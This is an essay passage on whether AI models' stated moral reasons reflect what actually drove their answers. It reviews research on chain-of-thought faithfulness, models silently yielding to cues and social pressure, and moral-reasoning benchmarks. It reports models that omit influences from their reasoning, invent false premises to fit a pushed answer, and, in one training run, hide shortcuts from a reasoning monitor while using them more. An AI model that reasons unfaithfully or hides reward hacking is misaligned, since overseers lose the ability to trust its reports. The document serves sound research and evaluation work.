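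By these standards, the colleague's question came too late to improve the nurse's decision. It may improve her next one, if she knows beforehand that someone she respects will ask about it and can't guess what answer that person would like. If the senior nurse on the ward were known to think that nurses should always tell families everything at once, people would probably learn to do that from being asked the same question.

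Lerner and Tetlock also found that people who must justify how they reached a decision tend to think more carefully than those who must answer only for how it turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews the benefits of the first approach but also finds blind spots in the research. Among forecasters, for example, those who answer for both their methods and their results have been more accurate than those who answer for their methods alone. Forecasters, however, find out whether they were right. A ward that judged its nurses by outcomes would have to count something, such as complaints, and a nurse can avoid complaints by telling each family whatever it most wants to hear. Asking her how she decided is harder to replace with a number, but she could also learn to give the approved account of how she reads a family, whether or not she has looked at them.

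## Do AI systems' stated moral reasons show what produced their answers?

Suppose a trainee on the ward describes the dying man's family to an AI model and asks whether to tell them that evening what his last days will be like. She mentions that the senior nurse would wait. The model recommends waiting until morning, and its stated reason is that the family have not yet taken in the first answer. This reason is as good as the nurse's own, but the model may have recommended waiting only because the trainee said the nurse would wait.

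It is easier to test whether a model's explanation is faithful than to test a person's. Nobody can rerun the nurse's evening with one detail changed, but the trainee can ask the model again in a new conversation and leave out the remark about the senior nurse. If the model now recommends telling the family at once, and keeps doing so when she repeats the question, then the remark made the difference and the first explanation left it out. Researchers can also delete a model's reasoning or look at the calculations inside it.

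### Where a model's reasons come from

A language model is a program that produces text one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it converts all the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation to get a probability for each possible next piece. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. It learns to do this by training on an enormous amount of writing, including people's often mistaken explanations of their own decisions.

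Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model uses what it has already written to calculate each next piece of text, so the reasoning can shape the answer, much as working out a sum on paper shapes the total. But the model's internal calculations may favour one answer before the reasoning starts, and the reasoning may then lead to that answer without having determined it.

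If the trainee asks for reasons afterwards, the model's answer is already part of the text, and the model produces the kind of explanation that tends to follow such a question and answer. It can still draw on some of its earlier internal calculations, so the explanation may be accurate, but one that was only plausible would read just as well.

Later training may not favour accuracy either. Developers have people or other models rate a model's responses, then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters like. The raters see the text but not the calculations behind it. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) suspect that this teaches models to bring up human rights and universal principles whenever they meet a moral dilemma, whether or not those principles affect their choices.

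### Adding a cue

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to the questions they gave to language models. One cue was an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and another was a pattern in the position of the correct answers in the worked examples. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that these cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. Similarly, the shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right didn't mention position.

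Young's own test follows a design that Yanda Chen and colleagues used in 2025:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again, with a cue that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the answer that the cue pointed to.
4. Check whether the written reasoning in those cases acknowledges the cue.

Young ran this test on 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 questions, most of them academic or scientific. The added text changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the written reasoning acknowledged it in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge the added text more often.

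How often the reasoning acknowledged the cue also depended on the kind of cue. It did so 79.4 percent of the time when the added text claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key. The figure was 53.9 percent for the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, the cue most like the trainee's remark about the senior nurse, and only 35.5 percent when the text claimed that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. So the models' reasoning was least informative about social pressure and the pressure to be consistent. People also tend to overlook social influences, like the bystanders who denied that other witnesses had affected them.

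A user who reads only the final answer learns much less about what influenced it. Using a keyword search, a cruder method, Young found acknowledgments of the cue in about 87.5 percent of the written reasoning and 28.6 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. But they may leave it out because answers are usually short and meant to settle the question, and nobody had asked these models what influenced them. Either way, the trainee could read a sensible answer that leaves out the senior nurse, even if the reasoning behind it discussed her at length.

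These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Chen and colleagues found acknowledgment rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, whereas Young found 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young's cues were more explicit, and Young's judge may have accepted more as an acknowledgment. Scoring the same 10,276 cases a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. The difference between the studies therefore doesn't show that models became twice as faithful in a year.

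The test also reveals little about influences that nobody thought to add. An explanation is incomplete if it leaves out a cue that changed the answer, but one that mentions the cue may still leave out something else. Models may also report some influences far more often than others. In another study that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time when solving logic puzzles, but reported fewer than 2 percent of the helpful ones. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a model would usually fail to mention helpful influences such as good advice from a senior nurse.

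Attempts to improve a model's written reasoning can make it a less reliable guide to what the model does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model's mentions of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while signs of them in its solutions rose by 26 percent.

### Taking the reasoning away

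Researchers can also delete the reasoning or put a mistake in it, which should often change the answer if the answer depends on the reasoning. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tried this on Claude models in 2023 and found that the effect varied a great deal from task to task.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, repeated the experiment with five small models from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. They asked each model four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a statement about history contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether some social behaviour was acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. For each model and task, the researchers took 50 questions the model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the model changed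 at most 20 percent of its answers.

They then replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, which changed answers more often. On the anachronism questions, every model changed its answer more than half the time, although reasoning barely improved most models' accuracy on that task.

These two results are compatible because a model may be able to reach an answer without its reasoning and still follow bad reasoning when someone supplies it, just as a person who knows the way home may take a wrong turn if a passenger insists on it. So if the trainee edited the model's reasoning and the advice changed, this would show that reasoning can affect the advice, but not that the original reasoning had produced it.

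### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

Cox and colleagues also looked for the answer inside the model before it had written any reasoning. They ended the prompt with "Let's think step by step:" and recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the colon. They then let the model reason and answer as usual. They did this for 500 questions in each task.

Next they averaged the internal states that had preceded a "yes" and, separately, those that had preceded a "no". Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

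w = (average state before "yes") − (average state before "no")

They measured how closely the model's state at the colon pointed along w for each of 500 new questions, and used this to predict the answer. A standard score for such predictions is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case points further along w than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

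On the questions about acceptable behaviour, the score was between 0.993 and 0.998 for all five models, so a model's verdict could be predicted almost perfectly before it did any reasoning. This resembles Haidt's account, in which people have a quick intuition and then look for reasons.

The prediction could rely on something obvious in the question, such as somebody shouting at a waiter, that would let an outsider guess the verdict too. The model might still decide later. To test this, the researchers added a multiple of w to the model's internal state at every step as it wrote. This often reversed the answer, and it was always more effective than an equally large change in an unrelated direction. The direction therefore seems to influence the answer as well as predict it. But the unrelated changes also reversed a fair number of answers, and in a model trained to reason at length, neither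 kind of change reversed many.

When the researchers pushed the models towards wrong answers, the models sometimes stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. Sometimes they made up a false premise to fit the answer, and one wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. People in Hall's survey similarly argued for opinions they had never expressed, although they could do so without inventing facts.

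Reasoning that comes after an answer can still be faithful, just as the nurse could work out her reason afterwards and still be right about it. The shouting might lead a model's internal calculations to produce the verdict "unacceptable", and then reasoning that cites the shouting. That reasoning would name the right cause even though it played no part in producing the verdict. Cox's experiments show that the written argument often doesn't produce the verdict. To find out whether the argument cites the right features of the case, someone would have to change those features and check whether the verdict changes.

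### When reasoning does some of the work

On the logic questions, the state at the colon predicted the answer much less well, with scores from 0.69 to 0.88, and reasoning improved accuracy in four of the five models. Gemma 2 9B got 65.4 percent of these questions right without reasoning and 89.6 percent with it. On the questions about acceptable behaviour, its accuracy was 89.8 percent without reasoning and 88.6 percent with it. Apparently these models worked out the logic problems as they wrote, but did not need to do so for the questions about behaviour.

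A model can do only so much calculation before it produces the next piece of text. When a problem takes more steps than that, the model can write down intermediate results and use them later. *MoReBench* (2025) similarly treats moral reasoning as a task that calls for working memory, since the model has to identify the considerations, weigh them and reach a conclusion that fits. It therefore takes the written reasoning to be an informative signal.

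The argument is plausible for complicated cases. If the trainee also mentions the brother abroad, the flight, the doctors' estimate and what the patient himself wanted, a model may need to write these down to take account of them all. The argument is less persuasive for cases the model could decide without doing so, and it is often hard to tell from outside which kind a case is. There is also some evidence that explicit deliberation makes models' moral verdicts only a little more stable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) found this in *The Fragility of Moral Judgment in Large Language Models*, which studied everyday conflicts that people had described on Reddit. The models' verdicts shifted when the researchers altered how the stories were presented.

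Bowen Baker and colleagues, whose argument Young summarises, think written reasoning can also help people notice dangerous behaviour even if it doesn't mirror the model's calculations, so long as the two are correlated. But someone who wants to know whether a model judges well also needs to know which considerations led to its answers.

### Do fine words go with matching choices?

Kasat and colleagues asked whether models' sophisticated moral language is closely related to what they choose. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, including Heinz and the drug, a runaway trolley, and a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth. They used three kinds of prompt, which simply asked for a response, told the model to reason step by step, or told it to answer as a moral philosopher, and collected more than 600 responses.

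Other language models then graded the responses on Kohlberg's six-stage scale, which runs from avoiding punishment (stage 1), through following the rules of one's society (stage 4), to universal ethical principles (stage 6). By the researchers' figures, about half of people's responses belong to stage 4 and only about 20 percent to stages 5 and 6. The graders placed 86 percent of the models' responses in stages 5 and 6. Even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. Telling models to reason step by step made no significant difference.

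Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have picked up the language of mature moral thinking without the thinking behind it. They also note that each model scored at nearly the same level in all six dilemmas, whereas people tend to reason at different levels about different problems. They conclude that the models were hardly responding to the particular dilemma.

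That conclusion is too strong. Two answers can both appeal to universal principles but have little else in common, if one is about a patient's right to the truth and the other is about the lives of five strangers. A thoughtful person who always reasoned from principles would also score at the same level each time. Kasat and colleagues admit that the top of Kohlberg's scale describes much the same language that developers reward in training, which makes the high scores less surprising. The judges were also models with that training, and the researchers did not compare their grades with those of human judges.

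The comparison between reasons and choices bears more directly on faithfulness. Overall, the two were fairly closely associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models regularly gave reasons from stages 5 and 6 while making choices that better fitted stages 3 and 4. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, two large models trained specifically to reason.

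If a model argues that life matters more than property and then recommends letting Heinz's wife die, its argument evidently didn't determine its choice. But it is doubtful how many of the mismatches were that plain. Kohlberg graded the reasons people gave, and someone at any stage could decide for or against stealing the drug, so it isn't clear what makes a choice belong to stage 3. A match between reasons and choice proves little, because anyone who composes reasons to suit a decision she has already made will also produce a match. The association of 0.61 is some evidence that the models are coherent, but it is compatible with their having composed every explanation after making the choice.

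### Giving way to pressure

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, studied an influence closer to the trainee's remark. They gave nine models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two possible answers. The moral questions came from a standard collection with an official answer to each. The researchers then put a note before the question that favored one answer but gave no argument for it. The strongest notes said either that leading experts considered that answer the only correct one or that nearly everyone had chosen it. Notes were helpful if they favored the official answer and misleading if they favored the other.

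A sensible respondent should give way more readily when the note is right, and the models did so on factual questions. They corrected 40.2 percent of their wrong answers after a strong helpful note and abandoned 31.8 percent of their right answers after a misleading one. On moral questions the figures were 36.8 and 37.1 percent, so the models gave way about equally often whether the note was right or wrong, which Kim and Flanigan call directional blindness.

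The moral half of this comparison has a serious problem. Before anyone added a note, the models agreed with the official moral answers only 50.3 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. Even GPT-4o agreed only 48.6 percent of the time. If a model's answers are unrelated to the official ones, the answers counted as right are roughly a random half, and there is no reason to expect it to stick to them more firmly than to the rest. The two rates would then be about equal however the model responded to the notes. So the result may reflect the questions, or how the researchers presented them, rather than a weakness specific to morality.

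They also report findings that don't depend on the official answers. A note containing no argument reversed more than a third of the models' moral answers. Even when models gave their first answer a probability above 90 percent, they abandoned 41.2 percent of their officially correct moral answers, compared with 19.3 percent of their factual ones. Telling models not to conform to outside opinion roughly halved the reversal rates, whether the advice was good or bad.

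Surprisingly, writing out their reasoning made the models more likely, on average, to follow the notes. When Kim and Flanigan asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, the models followed about 51 percent of the moral notes of both kinds. GPT-4o followed misleading notes 34.1 percent of the time with this reasoning and 13.1 percent without it. In a smaller trial with no limit on the length of its reasoning, it followed misleading expert opinions on moral questions 56 percent of the time. Not every model showed this increase, and GPT-4o-mini followed notes less often when it reasoned. All nine models are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so current models may behave differently.

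The researchers also had a model classify 500 pieces of reasoning from cases in which a misleading note had succeeded. Half were about moral questions. Of these, 16 percent reached the official answer in the reasoning but gave the other one as the final answer. In 81.6 percent, the note had influenced the reasoning itself. One model, for example, explained that staying up late to help one's boss is "commonly accepted in professional settings", and so is morally acceptable. Fewer than 1 percent relied only on the note.

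This is the worst case for someone reading the explanation. A reader can notice when a model reasons one way and answers another, but not when it turns the pressure into a plausible premise. If the senior nurse's opinion had swayed the trainee's model, we should expect it to write something like "The family have not taken in the first answer yet."

### Can models report what guides their choices?

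The studies so far mostly show inaccurate explanations, but Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Interpretability* that models can sometimes accurately describe what guides them. Their experiment also avoids a weakness in Nisbett and Bellows's study, where outsiders could guess the right explanation as well as the women who had judged the job applicant could.

The researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences that nobody could have guessed. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was buying a condo. For each character they drew five weights at random between −100 and +100, which fixed how much the character cared about such things as ceiling height and floor area. The character always chose the option with the higher total:

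total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each x is how much of a feature the option has, and each w is the weight on that feature. A negative weight on ceiling height would make Macbeth prefer low ceilings. The researchers trained the models on 50 of each character's choices and never showed the models the weights.

They then had the models make new choices for the characters, and worked out from those choices which weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they would weigh each feature, without letting them make the choice or see their earlier ones. The reported weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which hadn't been trained on these choices, served as the outsiders. Their reports had almost no relation to the real weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense can't explain the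 result.

After the researchers trained the models to report the weights of half the characters correctly, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences that the experiment hadn't given them.

Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting. Training a model to choose low ceilings may also train it, separately, to describe itself as preferring them. Its reports would then be accurate here, but later training might change one tendency without the other, for example if raters rewarded the model for describing itself as caring about patients' rights. Such a mismatch would be less likely if the model based its reports on the same calculations that produce its choices.

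Earlier work also suggests that what models say about themselves is not always made up. Felix Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained to predict their own responses did so better than other models could. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to take risks described themselves as risk-seeking without being told they were.

Researchers could apply the method used for condo choices to moral decisions. They could train a model to give definite weights to candour, a family's distress and a senior colleague's opinion, and then ask it what the weights are. If it did as well as GPT-4o did after practice, its reports would be useful evidence about what generally guides it. They would still be wrong fairly often about a particular weight, and a wrong report would look like a right one. A trainee who wanted to know whether the senior nurse's opinion had decided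 the model's answer would do better to ask again without mentioning that opinion.

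## Should good reasons count as evidence that an AI system judges well?

The ward's manager has to decide whether to let trainees consult the AI model. She needs to know whether it judges well across many families, and it would be convenient if she could tell from the reasons it gives.

She can't rely on its recommendations alone. Suppose she tries it on ten old cases and it agrees with the senior nurse about nine. If nine of the ten families were stunned, a model that always recommended waiting would have done as well. The model might also have learned to predict what nurses say. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compare this with a system that perfectly predicts how people answer questions in mathematics, including their common mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes a number smaller. Nobody would call that system good at mathematics. Yet according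 to Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar in *Beyond Verdicts*, most tests of models' moral abilities mainly measure whether models match human judgments.

Looking at reasons also helps when sensible people disagree about the verdict. Two good advisers might differ over whether to tell a family the news that evening, but an adviser who never asked whether anyone had a flight to book would have overlooked something relevant, whatever she decided.

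### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* is a test built on this idea. Fifty-three experts, most of them with doctorates, wrote its criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 moral dilemmas. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, and the test has 23,018 in all. They cover whether the reasoning identifies what is relevant, proceeds clearly, explains how the considerations bear on one another, helps the person act, and avoids harmful or illegal advice. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). For the trainee's question, an expert might give +3 for asking whether anybody has to decide something that night, +2 for recognising that shocked people take in little, and −3 for suggesting that she mislead the family.

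Another language model checks the criteria one at a time. Reasoning that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100, and the reverse scores 0. The scoring doesn't seem to favour particular conclusions. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, the two sets scored almost the same.

The researchers graded the written reasoning of 14 models. On average, it met 81 percent of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 48 percent of those about weighing considerations against one another. Scores barely correlated with how well the models did at mathematics or coding. In several families of models, the largest did worse than a smaller one, perhaps because large models can reason more without writing it down. If so, the test partly measures how much of its reasoning a model writes out. The nurse who says "It was not the moment" would meet almost none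 of the positive criteria.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the low scores are due more to the test than to the models. They had models write the criteria, as the experts had done. In 100 cases, the lists by three leading models covered between 84 and 89 percent of the content of the experts' lists, although the same models' ordinary answers had scored only 68 to 72. Zhu and Lazar also found that many of the experts' criteria were too specific under the test's instructions, which call for criteria that describe what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 judged that 44 percent of the criteria broke this rule and proposed new wording, which a second model reviewed. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

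This is a reasonable correction, but it makes a high score less informative. On the revised test, Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Either the two reason about ethics almost equally well, or the test doesn't measure the difference. Listing what people usually consider at a deathbed is also easier than seeing which of those things matters to a particular family. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could do well on tidy dilemmas and fail where it has to work out for itself what matters.

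### When nobody highlights what matters

The trainee had already done much of that picking out when she wrote her question. She told the model that the family had just heard the man would die, and she left out the television in the corner and the son's complaint about the car park. The nurse at the bedside had all of this in front of her and had to notice which parts mattered.

Kilov and colleagues tested whether models could do this too. They asked for five things:

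1. Name the morally relevant features of a situation.
2. Divide 100 points among them according to importance.
3. Say why each feature matters.
4. Reach an overall judgment.
5. Say what further information would help.

In the first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people answered these questions about 12 published stories, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. No model did worse than the ordinary people at any of the tasks, and several did better. But writers of published stories tend to highlight what matters by leaving out irrelevant details and using words like "steal" and "lie" that signal what is at stake.

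In the second experiment, the researchers used 12 new stories, with loaded words removed and irrelevant facts mixed in with the relevant ones. Three of the six models now did worse than ordinary people at picking out the relevant features. The gap was largest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers estimated that an assessor would prefer the human answer to Claude's about 59 percent of the time. Two of the three also did worse at weighing the features. But all six still did about as well as people at explaining why the features they had chosen mattered and at drawing a conclusion from them.

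So the models were better at explaining features of the stories than at noticing the right ones. A manager who read only the explanations could easily have missed this problem, since a model can explain the wrong features clearly. The results call for caution because the human answers were the best of several for each story, the assessors may have been swayed by style, and all six models date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models may notice more. Professional philosophers did no better than anyone else.

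### A good reason is cheap for a model

In *Nature* in 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguished moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. They call the difficulty of telling the two apart the facsimile problem. A model may work through a moral question, or it may reproduce patterns from what people have written about similar ones. Freire, Nahon and colleagues point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) that we often explain people's performance by their competence, but we can't simply infer a language model's competence from its good answers.

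The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the paper, told UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." He doesn't think current systems have moral competence but allows that future ones might. Because of the facsimile problem, fluent answers can't settle whether current systems have it. But the problem doesn't show that May is right about them, because a model could learn from human writing and also come to respond to the right considerations.

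A good explanation is weak evidence of good judgment, even from a person. But a trainee who explains well why a frightened family needs time has usually had to learn something about such families. A language model can produce an equally good explanation with much less understanding of the case, because it has trained on a vast number of human justifications. People rate such justifications highly. In an experiment by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants rated a model's moral evaluations higher in quality than people's.

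How much should the manager learn from a good justification, then? Imagine 200 models, of which 100 judge well and 100 judge badly, and suppose she has picked one at random. Every number in this example is invented. Suppose 95 of the good judges and 85 of the poor ones would give her a good justification. If she hears one, she is dealing with one of 180 models, 95 of which judge well, so her confidence should rise from 50 percent to

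95 ÷ (95 + 85) ≈ 53 percent.

Now suppose she tests whether the model's recommendations are consistent, and 90 of the good judges would pass but only 30 of the poor ones. A pass would raise her confidence to 90 ÷ 120, or 75 percent. The table also shows what her confidence would be after a failure in each case.

| What the manager observes | Good judges, out of 100 | Poor judges, out of 100 | Her confidence that the model judges well |
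|---|---|---|---|
| A good justification | 95 | 85 | 53% |
| A bad justification | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| A pass on the consistency test | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| A failure on the consistency test | 10 | 70 | 13% |

The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often good judges pass than poor ones. If only 40 of the poor judges could give a good justification, hearing one would raise her confidence to 70 percent. Justifications that are easy to produce are weak evidence because poor judges can give them about as often as good judges. But a bad justification would still halve her confidence, so even on these assumptions she should read the model's reasons, mainly to look for bad ones.

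Nobody knows the real percentages, because researchers have no agreed set of good and poor moral judges to measure. The fewer poor judges a reader thinks can explain themselves well, the more weight that reader will give to reasons. Seeing a very small model score 89 will probably reduce that weight.

### Holding a model to its reason

A stated reason can also be useful in a different way. Suppose the model recommends waiting because the family have not taken in the first answer. The manager can treat this as a commitment about other cases, and check whether the model keeps it:

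1. She changes the feature it cited. The family are now calm and have plainly understood. The model should be less inclined to recommend waiting.
2. She changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the day of the week or the wording of the question. The recommendation should stay the same.
3. She keeps the cited feature and adds a stronger reason on the other side, such as a brother abroad who has to book a flight tonight. The model should recommend telling them.

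Haas and colleagues recommend varying both relevant and irrelevant details in this way. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

The manager would have to ask each question many times, because a model's answers vary by chance. She also shouldn't expect the recommendation to reverse every time she changes the feature the model cited. The model might still recommend waiting when the family is calm, because the doctor who knows the case comes back in the morning. But if it recommended waiting every time the family was calm, and gave a new reason each time, its reasons would evidently not be guiding its advice.

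This approach doesn't depend on whether the original explanation was faithful. In a new conversation, a model usually has no record of the reason it gave the last trainee, so the manager can only check whether its new advice fits that reason. She may find this enough, since she wants to know what advice the next trainee will get.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ran a test of this kind on nine models, although they chose the features to vary themselves rather than using ones the models had cited. In one of the three scenarios, a model working in technical support can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down because of the cost. The researchers raised the price in five steps, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They also worded the scenario in five ways, keeping every relevant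 fact the same, and ran each combination 100 times.

The models responded fairly sensibly to the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96 percent of the time at the lowest price and 2 percent at the highest. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, the choices either moved in one direction as the stakes rose or hardly moved. But rewording also had large effects. It changed the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an option by 99 percentage points at one level of stakes, and it changed the rate for eight of the nine models by more than 50 points in at least one case.

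Some models also held on to a commitment for too long. In a scenario about a financial company's privacy policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept telling a customer the details even after the legal team said the internal documents contained errors and the customer asked to read the policy online. A nurse who kept waiting after hearing about the flight would make a similar mistake.

Libert and colleagues suggest that such systems are not yet the kind of thing that can be aligned with anyone's values. Three forced-choice scenarios are weak support for such a broad conclusion. But sensitivity to wording would still matter on a ward, because two trainees will describe the same family differently.

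In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models choose consistently. They repeatedly asked five models which of two moral violations, such as a betrayal and an act of cruelty, was worse. If a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no ranking of the three can explain its choices, even if it can give a good reason for each one. Of 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking if the model only had to pick the higher-ranked violation at least half the time, and 8 did if it had to do so at least 90 percent of the time. Reversing the order of the two options changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons, either by producing a different ranking or by changing which choices did not fit the ranking.

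When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking that none of their separate sets of choices had shown. The manager should therefore look at individual cases and not only at an overall score. The researchers ran the models without written reasoning, so models that reason first might be more consistent.

### Do the reasons survive questioning?

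The highest grade of articulacy is being able to defend a reason against objections. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) tested this in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* by giving the same nine models 200 dilemmas with no clearly right answer. A language model acting as judge identified the type of argument each model had used and asked the standard critical questions for that type. A model that had argued from the family's need for time might have to say whether that need could be met another way. Two language models then graded whether the replies were believable, relevant and sufficient.

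The models failed on at least one criterion in only 18 percent of the gradings, and two models accounted for about two-thirds of the failures. Outright contradiction or abandonment of the original argument occurred in about 2 percent. Henselmans and colleagues think this counts against the strongest version of the facsimile worry, according to which a model that merely imitates reasoning should be unable to defend its argument when someone questions the steps. But people's writing also contains many replies to objections, and a model could learn to imitate those too.

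Models that could defend their verdicts also weren't always consistent. GPT-5.4 had the best average score for its defences, but the lowest overall consistency score in the study by Libert and colleagues. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different dilemmas and GPT-5.4 helped grade the defences. Still, if the manager had questioned the nine models and chosen the one that argued best, she could have ended up with the least consistent one.

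Low-scoring defences typically weakened a claim when challenged, which may or may not be a fault. If the manager asks, "What if someone has a flight to book?" and the model replies that in that case the trainee should not wait, it has improved its answer. But if it weakens its advice a little after every question until it recommends nothing in particular, it is no use to her. The grading method detects that a claim has become narrower but doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it could penalise a model for adding a sensible exception.

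The study also compared the reasoning that models wrote before their verdicts with the justifications they gave to the reader. The researchers could not do this for GPT-5.4 because OpenAI encrypts its reasoning, and they had only summaries for two other models. All eight models they could compare defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications. The reasoning and the justifications used different types of argument in 20 to 42 percent of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8 percent of the reasoning and 16 percent of the justifications. A reader who sees only the justification might think that a model gives more weight to consequences than its reasoning suggests, and so test it on the wrong commitment.

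### Reasons that people are owed

So far the manager has used reasons as evidence, but people affected by a decision may want reasons so that they can challenge it. Suppose the hospital lets a model decide who gets the next free hospice bed, and it puts the dying man third because he is likely to live for several weeks. When his son asks why, he learns very little from the answer about whether the model judges well in general. But he may know that the doctors revised their estimate that morning, and he can say so.

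People owe explanations to those they affect partly out of respect, and a hospital that hands a decision to a model still owes the son one, because it chose to use the model and can change the result. Henselmans and colleagues borrow a related distinction from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, between a justification addressed to nobody in particular and one addressed to the people affected, who can challenge it. They admit that their own test is of the first kind. When an adviser yields to a reasonable objection from the son, the second kind is working as intended.

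The hospital needs to do more than pass on what the model writes. If the estimate of several weeks had no influence on the ranking, the son could correct it and his father would still be third. The hospital can guard against this by making the stated reason binding, so that a person has to decide the case again if the reason turns out to be false. The son's objection then has an effect however the model produced the ranking. He may also need someone to help him object. Henselmans and colleagues cite research in which leading models were more persuasive than prepared human debaters, so he might drop a good point after reading a fluent reply.

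### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to use judgment in their published descriptions of how the models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI explains that more capable models will need judgment in situations that their instructions don't cover. The company is exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter. This resembles Annas's view that a learner can stop relying on rules only once she understands what they are for.

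Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude puts more weight on handling real situations well than on theorising about ethics, and notes that many people are wise without much interest in moral theory. This is closer to Stichter's view. The constitution also says that the reasoning Claude writes before an answer should reflect what actually drives its behaviour, which requires the explanation to be faithful but not necessarily eloquent.

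These documents describe the companies' aims but don't show that the models meet them. They may even make good explanations slightly weaker evidence of good judgment, because training a model to fit a description of good judgment also teaches it what good judgment sounds like. *Governing AI through character*, a critical study of Anthropic's public texts, adds that the company decides which kinds of disagreement count as good judgment. Under those texts, Claude may disagree open-mindedly or refuse a harmful request, but other disagreement counts as misalignment. Anthropic also makes many moral choices earlier, when it selects the principles and examples for training. If the son objects to how a model weighs his father's last weeks against another patient's, the hospital may be unable to answer him fully without asking the company that trained the model.
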